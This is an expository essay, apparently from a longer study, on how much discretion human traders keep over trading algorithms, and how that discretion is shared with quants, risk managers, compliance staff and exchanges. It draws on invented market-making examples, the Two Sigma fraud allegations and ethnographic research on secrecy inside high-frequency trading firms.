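In this invented example, a program makes a market in one share. It estimates the share's current worth, or fair value, at $100.00. It bids $99.98 and offers at $100.02. The 2 cents between fair value and each quote is the half-spread, half the gap between the two prices.

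The program also lowers both quotes by 1 cent for every 1,000 shares it holds:

- bid = fair value − half-spread − 1 cent for each 1,000 shares held
- offer = fair value + half-spread − 1 cent for each 1,000 shares held

When it holds 2,000 shares, the algorithm therefore bids 99.96 and offers at 100.00. The lower bid makes it less likely to buy more, and the lower offer attracts buyers, so the holding tends to shrink without anyone placing a trade. The table shows what happens when the trader steps in.

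| What the trader does | Shares held | Bid | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 99.98 | 100.02 |
| Nothing | 2,000 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| Widens the half-spread to 5 cents | 0 | 99.95 | 100.05 |
| Widens the half-spread to 5 cents | 2,000 | 99.93 | 100.03 |
| Cuts the position limit to 1,000 shares | 2,000 | none | 100.00 |
| Switches the share off | 2,000 | none | none |

Traders usually widen the half-spread because they fear that some customers know more than they do. Suppose some customers know the price is about to move by 10 cents. At a half-spread of 2 cents, the program earns 2 cents a share from an ordinary customer and loses 8 to an informed one, so it breaks even when one trade in five is with an informed customer. If a rumour raises the informed share to two in five, the program loses 2 cents a share on average. With a half-spread of 5 cents, it would earn 1 cent a share.

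That calculation assumes that the same customers keep coming. If rivals still quote 99.98 and 100.02, a buyer reaches the program's offer only after buying everything they offer, and someone in that much of a hurry is more likely to know something about where the price is going. Widening the quotes also makes it harder to sell the shares the program holds. With 2,000 shares in hand, its offer of 100.00 was the lowest in the market. At 100.03 it is above the rivals' 100.02, so the program keeps the shares for longer, just when the trader thinks them risky. To fix this, the trader has to change a second setting. Lowering the quotes by 2 cents per 1,000 shares held, instead of 1, would bring the offer down to 100.01.

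When a trader cuts the position limit, a programmer has already decided how the program will respond. In the simplest design, the program withdraws its bid and waits for buyers until it holds fewer than 1,000 shares. A different design would immediately sell the extra 1,000 shares to the rivals bidding 99.98, for $20 less in total than their fair value.

Switching the share off cancels both quotes and leaves the rest of the program running. But the firm still owns 2,000 shares and loses $20 for every cent the price falls. The trader has to decide whether to sell them, offset the risk elsewhere or wait.

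### Tuning the estimate

The example assumed a fair value of $100.00, but a program has to calculate that value, and traders can influence how it does so. MacKenzie found that high-frequency trading (HFT) algorithms in US shares widely use four classes of data: share-index futures, whose prices usually move slightly before the shares do; changes in the order book; the same share on other exchanges; and related shares.

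Suppose the invented program uses only the first two, and the order book points to a price of 99.98 and the futures to 100.02. Equal weights give a fair value of 100.00. If the trader raises the weight on futures to three-quarters, fair value becomes 100.01 and every quote rises by a cent.

The hedge fund manager in the Foresight interviews who thought tuning was the core of the job was talking about these weights. He told Beunza and colleagues that the basic model is the same at every firm, that the weights are the "secret sauce", and that traders constantly adjust them. If he is right, traders influence one of the few things that distinguish a firm from its competitors.

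His account is hard to check, and it leaves open how far a trader may move a weight. MacKenzie's interviewees also called private knowledge "secret sauce", and he did not press them for details. Tuning may therefore be the most valuable decision traders make as well as the one outsiders know least about.

Traders also decide how much to trade, and they still ask other people for information to help them do so. Another hedge fund manager in the Foresight study kept in touch with friends at banks every day. He wanted to know whether others were still trading and taking risks, because his fund didn't want to be "too big or too small in the market". He did not care which way his friends expected prices to go. In the invented example, a trader could change the position limit in response to how much others were trading.

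### Toggling

Traders can also toggle, that is, switch a strategy or a security on or off. Seyfert's *Automation and Affect* describes this best. The study draws on visits to 25 companies and conversations between 2014 and 2016 with about 50 people, most of whom worked at HFT firms with five to a hundred employees.

One of them, whom Seyfert calls High Frequency Trader A, explained what he does when a takeover bid or a rumour affects a share. He first widens the gap between his buying and selling prices while he looks for more information. As a last resort, he stops quoting. As in the invented example, he makes this choice because a rumour means that somebody may know more than he does.

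In Seyfert's account of such a decision, the trader first checks whether the program's order was correct and reads the headlines for an outside cause. He may then change the parameters, or "land" the algorithm or one module of it. Sometimes a trader should hold a program back. On 6 March 2015, the US government published its monthly jobs figures about 62 seconds late. A program set to trade on the figures at the scheduled time could have started from a false assumption, so a trader needed to delay it or change its settings.

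Trader A also said that models work well for the standard 95% of cases, and he doubted that it was worth spending 80% of a firm's time on the last 1%. On his account, firms leave these decisions to people because they are too rare or awkward to be worth automating. They can be the profitable ones, and Trader A wanted to be in the market when others panicked because prices then overshoot. A third trader described colleagues who bought or sold by hand when the market offered more than their system would take.

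Some firms automate even the decision to exit a position. The manager of a small quantitative fund told Beunza and colleagues that if a price moved by 2 or 3% on news his model could not read, the model lowered its confidence level for the forecast and sold its holdings. Trader A would have had to judge the same price move himself, though both firms could describe their traders' jobs in the same words.

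### A market maker who may not leave

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a market maker has less freedom to stop quoting. Under the 2008 design that Beunza and Millo studied, the exchange renamed its specialists "designated market makers" and gave them algorithms. These market makers gave up their advance look at the order book but still had a duty to quote, which was lighter than before.

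Beunza and Millo watched one of these market makers for an hour in 2009. He stood at his post facing six screens, and no broker came to talk to him. He said he used to watch a run of sales, see buying return and feel in his belly that it was time to buy. Now his algorithm started buying whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price.

The rule makes part of his old judgement explicit, but it leaves out the order in which sales and purchases arrived, which a gut feeling could respond to. The three-dollar threshold takes in only how far the price has moved. He told Beunza and Millo that the algorithm reproduced his old approach, but they could not tell from an hour at his post whether it did so well or how often he changed the threshold.

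The market makers kept far more discretion at the open and the close, when they held auctions by hand. Each auction gathered the waiting orders and filled them at one price. The market maker could open a share at the price he expected it to reach in the first few minutes, even if the last orders pointed to a different price. Under the exchange's first automated design, the open and the close brought in as much as 70% of specialists' income, so the hours when the algorithms traded could be less lucrative even though they made up most of the day.

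Manual auctions could also take place in the middle of the day, but the market maker did not choose when. The exchange's system switched a share to manual trading if its price moved beyond a fixed threshold. Before the conversion, specialists had made a similar decision themselves, routinely freezing the automatic matching of small orders while they held an auction. In 2003, the US market regulator sued several of them over this and other practices. The specialists replied that nobody could run an auction while prices kept moving. In line with their argument, the later system paused automatic trading for auctions, but a price threshold triggered the pause.

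### Choosing how to carry out an order

Traders who use execution algorithms instead choose the program, the pace and the time to start. A common type of program aims for the day's average price, weighted by how many shares trade at each price. It typically spreads its orders over the day to match when trading took place on previous days. Other programs track trading volume as it happens and trade faster when it rises.

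The Kansas fund whose sale preceded the Flash Crash was selling futures through a program that set its pace by current trading volume. According to Beunza and Millo's summary of the official investigation, high-frequency firms bought some of the futures and traded so actively that their volume reached 140,000 contracts. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although lasting buyers had become harder to find. Beunza and Millo call the original order a human error. The most important decision in it was the rule for the pace, which the fund's trader had chosen before the price collapsed.

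A trader can be free to choose between algorithms without knowing enough to choose well. One Foresight interviewee asked the head of trading at another fund about her slippage, the difference between a trade's expected and actual cost. She first said it was zero, then asked whether one basis point, a hundredth of 1%, sounded reasonable. On a $10 million order, one basis point is $1,000. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, she had no means of telling which algorithm was cheaper.

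Some brokers offer algorithms they didn't write. In 2011, a manager at a trading venue owned by an international bank said that smaller brokers, which couldn't keep up with the cost of technology, were among the venue's fastest-growing client groups. They used the bank's algorithms and kept their own customers. Beunza and colleagues thought this could be dangerous because the users might lack the practical knowledge that went into the programs.

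Automation can also give a trader more markets to choose from. The NYSE put execution algorithms on its floor brokers' handheld computers, so the brokers no longer had to walk from post to post. One broker, standing at his booth, said he was "technically in every one of the crowds". He could trade more stocks than before, but he learned less about each. When he messaged a colleague to ask about one of them, the colleague had nothing to tell him.

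Currency and bond desks do both kinds of work, because they quote prices to clients and trade to get rid of the resulting positions. The ethnography of currency dealers in Zurich describes desks where people still typed their quotes, so it can't show which decisions their successors make. A dealer who streams prices automatically has to choose a half-spread and a rule for shifting quotes, much like the invented market maker. In quieter markets, such as credit default swaps or older government bonds, a person has time to look at a price before it goes out.

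### Four tests of discretion

The same setting can give one trader real power and another almost none. Four tests help to tell the difference:

1. Scope is the range of settings a trader may change, and how far. Someone who can set the half-spread anywhere from 1 to 10 cents has more scope than someone who must choose between 2 and 3.
2. Frequency is how often the trader makes such a change. If nobody has used a power for years, it may exist only on paper.
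3. Time available is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which a change would be too late to help.
4. Approval is the question of whether somebody else must agree to the change first, or whether software can block it.

Frequency is the easiest of the four to misread, because adjusting a weight by tiny amounts all day may change very little, while a decision to stop quoting, made twice a year, may save the firm.

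Traders at specialist HFT firms have wide discretion. The traders Seyfert describes could change parameters, stop quoting a share and sometimes raise the limit on orders if they thought it would be profitable. They might not be allowed to override certain protection functions, some of which exchanges also monitored. They intervened often, and Seyfert found only one system that ran with little or no supervision, in a slow market.

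Whether a trader has time to make a decision depends on the problem. No trader can approve orders one by one at the speed of an HFT algorithm. But fast algorithms don't make a takeover rumour develop faster, and Trader A still had time to look for news. A faulty program can leave too little time to step in. If the invented market maker bought 100 shares five times a second by mistake, it would own 5,000 after ten seconds, so someone who needed ten seconds to react would have to rely on a limit set beforehand.

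Approval is harder to observe. The traders Seyfert studied apparently made ordinary changes on their own judgement, though a superior might be listening. At one firm, the program played sounds when it traded. During an interview, the head of trading heard it sell about 1,500 lots and hurried out to check with the person at the screen. This kind of supervision happens after the trade, so the trader can act without asking first.

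The NYSE's market makers had less scope for judgement during the day, because they owed the exchange a quote, and more in the auctions, where they helped to set the price. They exercised that judgement at least twice a day and had time for it, because a manual auction could take up to 30 seconds, whereas US rules required the exchange to answer orders within one second during normal trading. Under the first automated design, people had to hold auctions while the computer matched orders, and one specialist complained that "the order walks away from you". The later design gave people time by separating the two. But the exchange's threshold determined when an exceptional auction began, so on the fourth test the market makers had little say over when their discretion started.

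The results of the tests are less certain for bank desks. A currency dealer can widen an automatic quote, but the scope for this is narrower in practice because clients expect a price and will notice if it becomes poor or disappears. The time available varies more between markets than between banks. A dealer in a busy currency pair can do little about a single quote, while one who trades a contract a few times a day can consider each quote. Approval depends on a bank's internal rules, and a desk where every change needs a signature could fail this test even in a quiet market.

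### How much do a few settings decide?

The case for higher-level control is that one setting can change the terms of more trades at once than any pit trader could have. If the invented program trades a million shares a day, adding one cent to the half-spread earns an extra $10,000 a day, provided the customers stay. Real margins can be just as thin. An executive in the Foresight study said his firm was content to earn one cent on a trade because it did billions of them.

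But a trader can have little choice over a setting that affects a million trades. If the firm allows a half-spread of only 2 or 3 cents, the trader's decision affects every trade but is limited to two options. Competition would narrow the choice even if the firm set no limits. At 5 cents, the invented program loses ordinary customers to its rivals. At 1 cent, it breaks even only if at most one trade in ten is with an informed customer, compared with one in five at 2 cents. On a calm day, the firm's owner and its most junior trader would probably choose much the same setting.

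The range of sensible settings becomes much wider when something unusual happens. During a market rumour, a half-spread of 2 cents, one of 5 cents and no quote at all can lead to very different results, and the model may have no data on which to choose between them. Trader A saw himself as useful in these situations, and they are a better test of a trader's discretion than an ordinary morning. The HFT traders in Seyfert's study kept a good deal of discretion in such situations because they could both widen their quotes and withdraw them. A trader who had the same controls but had to wait ten minutes for permission to use them might act too late, because informed customers could already have finished trading.

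## Who gained the discretion that traders lost?

A pit trader chose what to buy, when and from whom. In a firm that trades by algorithm, several people each make part of that choice, most of them before the trading day begins. If a trader needs permission to widen a quote or stop a program, someone else decides how much discretion the trader has.

### Ten thousand shares

The manager who called his traders "anti-traders" also described to Beunza and colleagues how his firm's system buys shares. A "predictor", a model that forecasts prices from data, signals that the system should buy 10,000 shares. Separate "order strategies" then work out how to buy them cheaply. A pit trader would have made both decisions himself. In a firm like this one, up to five people influence those decisions, though in a small firm one person may do several of the jobs.

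The quant chooses the data and the formula behind the forecast. At the manager's firm, the quant who did the research also codes the strategy and "owns" the predictors he works on. A trader who thinks the forecast is wrong can keep the program from buying, but to change the forecast itself he usually has to persuade the quant. That can be hard, because the quant has tests on past prices and the trader may have only an hour's experience of an odd market. Yet a model tuned to past prices is least reliable when market conditions are new, which is also when the trader is most likely to object.

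A developer turns the formula into a working program, unless the quant does it himself. The developer can hold up a change that both the quant and the trader want, on the grounds that it is untested. The manager of a small fund said he wrote sensitive trading code by hand because he would trust it only to somebody as "paranoid" as he was. At the bank-owned trading venue, the worst bottleneck in developing new systems was people's time for testing, not money.

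The risk manager limits what the program may do. If he caps orders at 2,000 shares and the order strategy generates one for 5,000, the pre-trade risk control blocks it, even if the quant, the developer and the trader all think the order is sensible. He doesn't have to show that the order is a mistake, because he set the limit in advance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK market regulator, examined ten firms that trade on their own account. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that many firms run such checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach of a limit cannot leave the firm.

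The compliance officer checks that the firm obeys the law and the exchanges' rules. He might object that the order strategy places and cancels orders in a way that could mislead other traders. Before the program runs, he has to rely on test results and the developer's explanation to know what it will do. Afterwards he has records of the actual orders, but the firm already owns the shares.

The trader starts the program, adjusts the settings he is allowed to change and can stop it. All five people can therefore prevent or delay the purchase, but only someone who can change the predictor can make it signal the purchase. Some of the traders Seyfert interviewed could also buy by hand, though most of the trades still originated with the model.

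### A researcher with access to the settings

Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm that trades by computer, split this work between its founders. According to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, John Overdeck oversaw the quants, or "modelers", who designed blueprints for trades, while David Siegel's engineers built the systems that made the trades possible.

In September 2025, US authorities accused one of the modelers, Jian Wu, of secretly changing his models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told Two Sigma that their forecasts were unique, but according to the SEC, his changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of the firm's other models.

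A copied forecast can do a lot of damage by leading a firm to invest too much. Suppose a firm invests $10 million in a share for each independent forecast that its price will rise. If two models reach this forecast independently, an investment of $20 million is justified. If one model copies the other, the firm still invests $20 million, although it has only one independent forecast. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. It puts the harm to clients at $165 million or more, which the firm repaid.

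Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that Wu changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. Prosecutors also accuse him of testing models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and, after the firm found out what he had done, of changing parameters again to hide it. The firm had paid him about $23 million for 2022. By his own account, he had earned $2.8 million the year before.

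These are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. He had already denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing. In it, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

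Statements by the SEC, which is suing him, support part of his defence. Earlier in 2025, it said that many Two Sigma employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the trading models. Staff had pointed out the weakness, and the firm took four years to address it. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

The firm formally approved each model as it stood on the day of its release, but anyone with access to the database could change how the model behaved afterwards, so the people with that access had the discretion. These weak controls would not excuse the deception that the authorities describe. If the allegations are true, one researcher altered the trading of client money on a scale that few traders could match. The authorities' account mentions no traders. Traders, risk managers and executives can overrule a change only if they know about it.

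### An exam for designers

In 2016 US regulators recognised that people who design trading algorithms do part of a trader's job. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves, already required traders and their direct supervisors to register, but not people who worked only on the programs. In February it proposed extending the requirement to people "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of trading algorithms (SEC, *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2016). The SEC approved the change in April.

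Under FINRA's proposal, algorithm designers and anyone who supervised their day-to-day work on the algorithms would have to pass an exam, according to SRFC, a law firm. FINRA thought better education could have prevented some of the misconduct it had seen. Securities Lawyer 101's *FINRA Proposes New Rules for Algorithmic Trading Strategies* explains that FINRA wanted designers to know the securities rules at least as well as individual traders must. Under FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, managers who supervise securities trading must now qualify as traders and pass a further exam.

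FINRA's licensing rule is good evidence that decisions have moved from traders to designers, since FINRA would otherwise have had little reason to license designers. The rule does less to control how designers use their power. A designer who knows the law can still misjudge what a program will do in a falling market. The exam also doesn't determine whether a trader can reject the designer's work.

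The rule also applies only to people who work for FINRA's member firms. It may not have covered Wu, because the SEC describes the Two Sigma companies that employed him as investment advisers, which are a different kind of business. Even if it did cover him, an exam on securities rules is a weak defence against somebody who knows them and conceals what he is doing.

### What can a compliance officer challenge?

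Compliance officers have the opposite problem from designers, because they know the rules but may not understand the program. Marc Lenglet's ethnographic study *Conflicting Codes and Codings* (2011) treats an algorithm as code that captures trading practices, and regulation as code that captures acceptable conduct. The compliance officer has to work out whether the two fit together, which is difficult because many of the rules concern a trader's intentions. An officer could ask a pit trader why he had withdrawn an offer, but if a program cancels an order, the officer has to ask the person who wrote the instruction, who may never have thought about that case.

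Germany's 2013 law requiring firms to tag their algorithms with a code made it easier to find the right person to question about an algorithm. Nathan Coombs found in *What is an algorithm?* (2016) that the rule strengthened compliance officers inside trading firms. One likely reason is that, to assign the codes, a firm must decide where one algorithm ends and another begins, and when a change creates a new one. A compliance officer who needs those answers has grounds to question a developer before anything goes wrong.

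The FCA found that the influence of compliance staff still varied widely in 2025. At some of the ten firms, they had strong technical knowledge and challenged developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market before it went live. At others, they knew too little to challenge much, and some also had a weak grasp of the pre-trade controls. The rules require compliance staff to have only a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. Some firms left most questions about conduct to post-trade checks.

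Firms also differed in how they handled changes to an algorithm that was already running. Most had a clear definition of a "material" change, which needs formal review. In the invented market maker, a trader may be able to raise the weight on futures prices from a half to three-quarters in seconds if the firm classes the change as minor, but several departments may have to agree if the firm classes it as material. The person who writes the definition therefore has a lot of influence over how much discretion the trader has.

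Some firms took this choice away from traders by requiring a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Others had not clearly documented which changes counted as material. Some lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them, and in some cases nobody had properly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls.

The review covered only ten firms, too few to represent the industry. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings, and it refers to "some" or "many" firms without giving numbers. Documents also describe who is supposed to approve a change, which at Two Sigma was apparently not the same as who could make one.

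### Limits from outside the firm

Engineers at the exchange, rather than anyone at the trading firm, now make some of the choices that pit traders used to make. They decide which instructions the exchange's computers accept and how those computers match orders. In *Automating Finance* (2019), Pardo-Guerra follows the engineers who built electronic markets and shows how people who had once worked in the background of stock exchanges came to shape the markets. They took over traders' decisions by building systems that every trader then had to use, rather than by telling traders what to do.

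Exchanges have added order types that are more complicated than a simple price limit. A trader who chooses a "price-slide" order, for example, leaves it to the exchange's software to adjust the order's price when prices on other exchanges change. Haim Bodek, a former high-frequency trader, said he had lost out because he was using the wrong order types. In 2011 he became a whistleblower and told the SEC that trading venues were giving some high-frequency trading firms preferential order types.

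Bodek's complaint was part of a wider effort to restrict HFT in the United States. Marti, Lawrence and Steele trace that effort from 2009 to 2016 in *Constructing Envelopes*, using 1,512 newspaper articles, transcripts of nine congressional hearings and interviews with 29 people. They use "envelope", a term from engineering, for a boundary that limits an algorithm's inputs and outputs without altering the algorithm itself. The risk manager's cap on order size is a similar boundary inside a single firm.

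Politicians and journalists began the campaign after the FBI arrested a former Goldman Sachs programmer in July 2009 on suspicion of stealing trading code. Few of them understood HFT, but they made speed an issue of fairness to small investors. Earlier complaints about fairness had mostly concerned insider trading or collusion. Regulators were poorly equipped to respond, and in 2010 the SEC's chair told Congress that the agency needed tools to keep up with firms that placed thousands of orders a second.

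People with more technical knowledge then shifted attention from the traders to the exchanges. Brad Katsuyama, a former bank executive, opened a trading venue called IEX in October 2013. IEX slightly delayed information passing between it and traders, and refused to rent HFT firms space next to its computers. Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* spread the argument in March 2014. Regulators later increased their oversight of HFT and levied much larger fines than before.

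Marti and colleagues conclude that these limits turned HFT from a threat into an unproblematic part of US securities trading. They explain well how outsiders can restrain a program that none of them fully understands. But they chose this case partly because the efforts to constrain HFT had succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often such efforts work. IEX never won more than a tiny share of the market. The reforms mainly concerned the advantages a firm could get from an exchange, and each firm still decided whether its traders could widen a quote or switch off a program.

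### Transfer or negotiation?

The simplest answer is that quants gained the discretion that traders lost. The hedge fund manager who thought tuning was the core of the job supported this view when he told Beunza and colleagues that a floor trader needed presence and quick arithmetic, whereas providing prices on a screen takes quantitative skills and technology. At the firm with the "anti-traders", each quant owned his models. FINRA's rule and the charges against Wu both concern people who can influence thousands of trades without working as traders.

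By contrast, another Foresight interviewee said that human traders control a system's parameters and negotiate the form of the models with quants and programmers. If so, a trader can influence the forecast before the program runs, as well as stop the program later. The constant tuning by the hedge fund manager's own traders fits this account better than the idea that traders lost all their discretion.

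This evidence comes from only one interview, and Beunza and colleagues summarise the point in a sentence. They don't describe a disagreement between a trader and a quant, or say who won. People can negotiate even when one of them has most of the power. A trader who is allowed to stop a profitable model has something to bargain with, but if stopping it costs the firm money, he will have to explain the decision to managers who can see the profits it had been making.

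Both views also assume that traders, quants and programmers are separate groups. One interviewee said that his firm's researchers did a lot of coding and that many of its best coders were quite good researchers. In a small firm, the person who designs the model may also watch it trade. That person has plenty of discretion, perhaps more than a pit trader had, but needs different training to get the job.

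Where traders and quants have separate jobs, the evidence suggests that quants gained the initiative and that more people came to share the power to refuse. The quant usually decides what the program looks for, and traders, risk managers, compliance officers and senior managers can each stop or restrict it. Negotiation probably matters most for settings such as the weights in a forecast, where the trader's recent experience and the quant's tests are both relevant. But it works only if the firm has settled who may change those settings. If the parameter database is open, a quant who expects to lose the argument can make the change anyway.

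## What do people inside a trading firm not know about its algorithms?

A trader needs to know roughly what a model does to bargain with a quant over it. In some high-frequency trading (HFT) firms he may not know, because managers divide up the code so that few people, if any, see all of it. Lange (2016) argues in *Organizational Ignorance* that firms do this to stop people from copying their trading strategies.

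### A loft near Wall Street

Lange visited five HFT firms, some for a few hours and one for six weeks, and carried out 82 interviews with traders and with the lawyers, compliance officers and technology suppliers who work with them. She was a sociologist who knew little about finance or programming, and the only woman in any of the firms. Traders rarely agreed to show her their desks. At first she could not watch them in the busiest hours, usually before noon, or see the displays of their running algorithms. She combined material from several firms into one account to protect people's identities, so the account may not match any single firm in every detail.

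At one firm Lange visited, in a loft near Wall Street, the traders joked and talked about the latest lawsuits but never shared information about the markets. Their programs, unlike the one Seyfert described, made no sound when they traded. Most of the traders she visited sat apart, some behind dividing walls, and had filters on their screens so that only someone directly in front could read the code.

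Even after the researcher had signed a confidentiality agreement, traders often answered her questions with "That I don't know". She suspected that they knew but weren't allowed to tell her. Then a lawyer who advised high-frequency trading firms on protecting their secrets suggested that the traders might really not know. One trader later told her that he knew in theory what should be in the software but could not have coded it. A partner in a company that supplied technology to such firms said that some heads of trading knew which products an algorithm traded, but not how it executed the trades.

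Another trader's behaviour complicates this explanation. He let Lange watch him trade, but first switched off the screen that showed his code. When she said she couldn't read code, he replied that he knew, but didn't want anyone to see him showing it to her. After everyone else had gone home, he explained in great detail how he had built the system and told her there was nothing more to it.

He clearly understood his own program. Lange takes the episode as evidence that traders act ignorant because they think the job requires it. If so, a trader who says "I don't know" in front of colleagues may know a good deal.

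### A jigsaw with no picture

Typically, a trader with mathematical training devises a strategy and tells the developers only as much of it as they need to write the code. A separate team sets price and loss limits. The lawyer described "horizontal" teams, in which everyone can open the source code and knows the strategy from start to finish, and "vertical" ones, in which developers may write parts for several traders and see only fragments of each strategy. The vertical model was more common among the fastest firms, though some firms used both. One chief executive said, "I can silo, using code passes, each of the individuals".

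A trader compared the vertical model to doing a jigsaw without the picture. Even the person who puts the system together may not understand every part of it. A programmer whose job interview Lange attended said he had "knitted together the whole system" but could not read all the code.

The fastest firms are the most secretive because their strategies are simple. One strategy is to watch for a price move in Treasury bonds in New York and trade the matching futures in Chicago before the news gets there. By Lange's figures, the standard connection takes 13 milliseconds and a microwave link about 8. The program has to be short to run quickly, and a short program is easy to rebuild at another firm. Ken Griffin, the head of the trading firm Citadel, was struck by "how many important ideas can be expressed in two sentences". Firms with more complicated strategies can risk sharing code within a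 team.

Firms can't rely on the courts to get a stolen strategy back. A lawyer who had run an HFT firm told Lange that theft is hard to prove, and that by the time a firm proves it, somebody else is already using the code. If a trader has never seen his neighbour's code, the firm doesn't have to worry that he'll take it when he leaves.

MacKenzie's interviews suggest that this arrangement hides less than it seems to. Because HFT algorithms in US shares widely use the same kinds of data, a trader who has never seen the source code can guess that his program follows share-index futures and the order book, though not how much weight it gives to each. One of Lange's traders said there was "no gold" in the code. Traders at these firms did guard how fast their systems could receive a message, analyse it and send out an order.

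### Two hundred vanishing offers

An invented example shows what a supervisor can and can't work out. He runs a market-making program that bids $99.98 for a share and offers it at $100.02. For simplicity, the program's quotes don't depend on how many shares it holds.

Within one second, 200 offers to sell at $100.03 appear in the order book, and each disappears after five milliseconds. The program treats them as a surplus of sellers and lowers both its quotes by 2 cents. Someone buys 3,000 shares from the program at $100.00. Then the offers stop, and the program raises its quotes again. At its usual price, it would have received $60 more.

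The supervisor sees the quotes dip and the shares being sold. He needs to see the code, or ask the developer who wrote that part, to find out whether the program is meant to count an offer that lasts five milliseconds. In a horizontal team he can do either immediately, but under the vertical model he may have to go through a manager to find out who the developer is. If the pattern recurs every ten seconds, half an hour's delay costs $10,800. He can switch the program off without understanding the problem, but he won't know what to fix or when it is safe to restart it.

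Even if he reads the code, he won't know why the 200 offers appeared. In *Bugs, predations or manipulations?*, Seyfert (2016) used fieldwork in HFT firms and an analysis of public debate to compare how regulators, market analysts and traders interpret such events. One group may see an error where others see predation or manipulation. Seyfert argues that the groups can disagree even when they don't lack information, because they have different "epistemic regimes", or ways of getting information and turning it into knowledge. Lange and colleagues explain that these regimes include people's tools and their general attitude, such as suspicion or worry.

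In the invented case, a trader used to faulty software might suspect a bug in another firm's program. Perhaps the program places an offer, mistakes it for somebody else's, cancels it and starts again. If so, the offers should keep coming whatever other traders do, and the firm behind them should profit only by luck.

A market analyst who looks for winners and losers might see an attack by a faster firm, one that was testing how other programs respond to brief offers so that it could trade on what it learned. The firm would have sold shares if anyone had accepted an offer in time. To check this interpretation, the analyst would ask whether the same firm bought the 3,000 shares.

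A regulator might suspect spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead others. If so, the firm wanted to buy cheaply and never meant to sell. The regulator would want to know who bought the 3,000 shares, but the answer would not distinguish spoofing from the analyst's explanation. The difference is whether the firm was willing to sell at $100.03, which the order book doesn't record. One of Lange's traders said of the order book, "In no way can I see the intention behind that trading pattern."

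That intention now matters more in law. Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, describe the prohibition of deception as a recent trend in HFT regulation.

People also disagreed about the Flash Crash of 2010, although far more evidence was available. Regulators concluded that fast algorithms had made the fall worse. The authorities later claimed that Navinder Singh Sarao's automated orders had contributed to the crash, but some researchers replied that this confused correlation with causation. Borch notes that others thought the crash had exposed deeper faults in the market's structure.

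Seyfert is right that more information won't always settle such arguments, partly because a regulator needs to decide whether somebody broke a rule, while a supervisor needs to decide whether to keep quoting. But the supervisor does need information about his own program, and under the vertical model his firm may be withholding it.

### What does secrecy protect?

Lange illustrates the danger of leaks with a case involving Citadel. She writes that former Citadel traders knew how the firm's algorithms would react and tried to lure them into losing trades with orders they meant to cancel. The Bloomberg passage she quotes blames a rival company's algorithm but doesn't mention former employees. If her account is correct, the traders didn't need to take the code because they knew how it behaved.

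Another chief executive told Lange that he kept traders ignorant of each other's work to make sure their strategies differed. This is sensible, given the harm that copied forecasts allegedly did to Two Sigma's clients. But keeping teams apart only prevents deliberate copying. If two teams arrive at the same strategy independently, neither can notice, so somebody above them has to compare what they trade.

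The vertical model can also make it easier to comply with regulations. Managers know who worked on which part of the code and when, so they can trace a fault to a person even if they don't understand the details. Lange speculates that ignorance may also be convenient for the people involved, since nobody can hold them to account for what they didn't know.

Some information still gets out through job interviews. At the interview Lange attended, traders and developers sat in a circle around the programmer and asked whom he coded for, what order types the firm used and how long it held its positions. He answered some of the questions. They asked only at the end whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He thought he had but believed it had probably expired, and the head of algorithmic trading said it was unenforceable in any case. The head of trading later told Lange that such interviews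 were the only real way to learn what other firms were doing.

Lange concludes that ignorance both prevents and encourages imitation. Traders who can't learn from the person at the next desk question strangers from other firms instead, so a supervisor may know more about a rival's order types than about a colleague's code.

Her interviewees also said that the vertical model kept traders and developers from learning from each other and the firm from building up knowledge. Some firms compromised by letting people see more of the code the longer they stayed. This limits the risk of leaks, but a new supervisor on a night shift may have little access to the code when he most needs it.

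Lange cites the bank trading room that Beunza and Stark studied as an example of a more open workplace. Its layout encouraged traders to work together, and they used hints from colleagues to supplement their models. A trader puzzled by a price in such a room can ask a colleague about it. The Foresight interviewee who described traders negotiating the form of models with quants and programmers also seems to have had a fairly open firm in mind, since traders could hardly negotiate over a model they weren't allowed to understand.

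The bank had less to lose from openness than HFT firms do, because its traders practised arbitrage that depended on judgement, which is harder to steal than a short program. Its example therefore doesn't show that HFT firms should copy it. Firms are more open when they have less to lose, so a fair comparison would need open and closed firms with similar strategies. Lange doesn't measure how long either kind takes to find a fault. Even with open code, people may not share what they know. If a firm paid each team only from that team's profits, a team that discovered why programs were losing money to vanishing offers would have a reason to keep quiet.

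A firm could give supervisors some of the information they need without giving them access to the code. In the invented case, a screen could show that the order book had lowered the quotes by 2 cents and that futures prices had had no effect. The supervisor would then know which part of the program to ask about. Someone who collected enough of these readings could start to work out the weights, but that would take longer than copying the code.

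### What would open code leave unknown?

Secrecy is only one reason people don't understand a trading program. Lange's *The noisy motions of instruments* draws on observation at a New York HFT firm and 50 interviews. It reports that the algorithms are "rather dumb and simple", because a program that has to be fast can process very little information, but that they interact in unpredictable ways.

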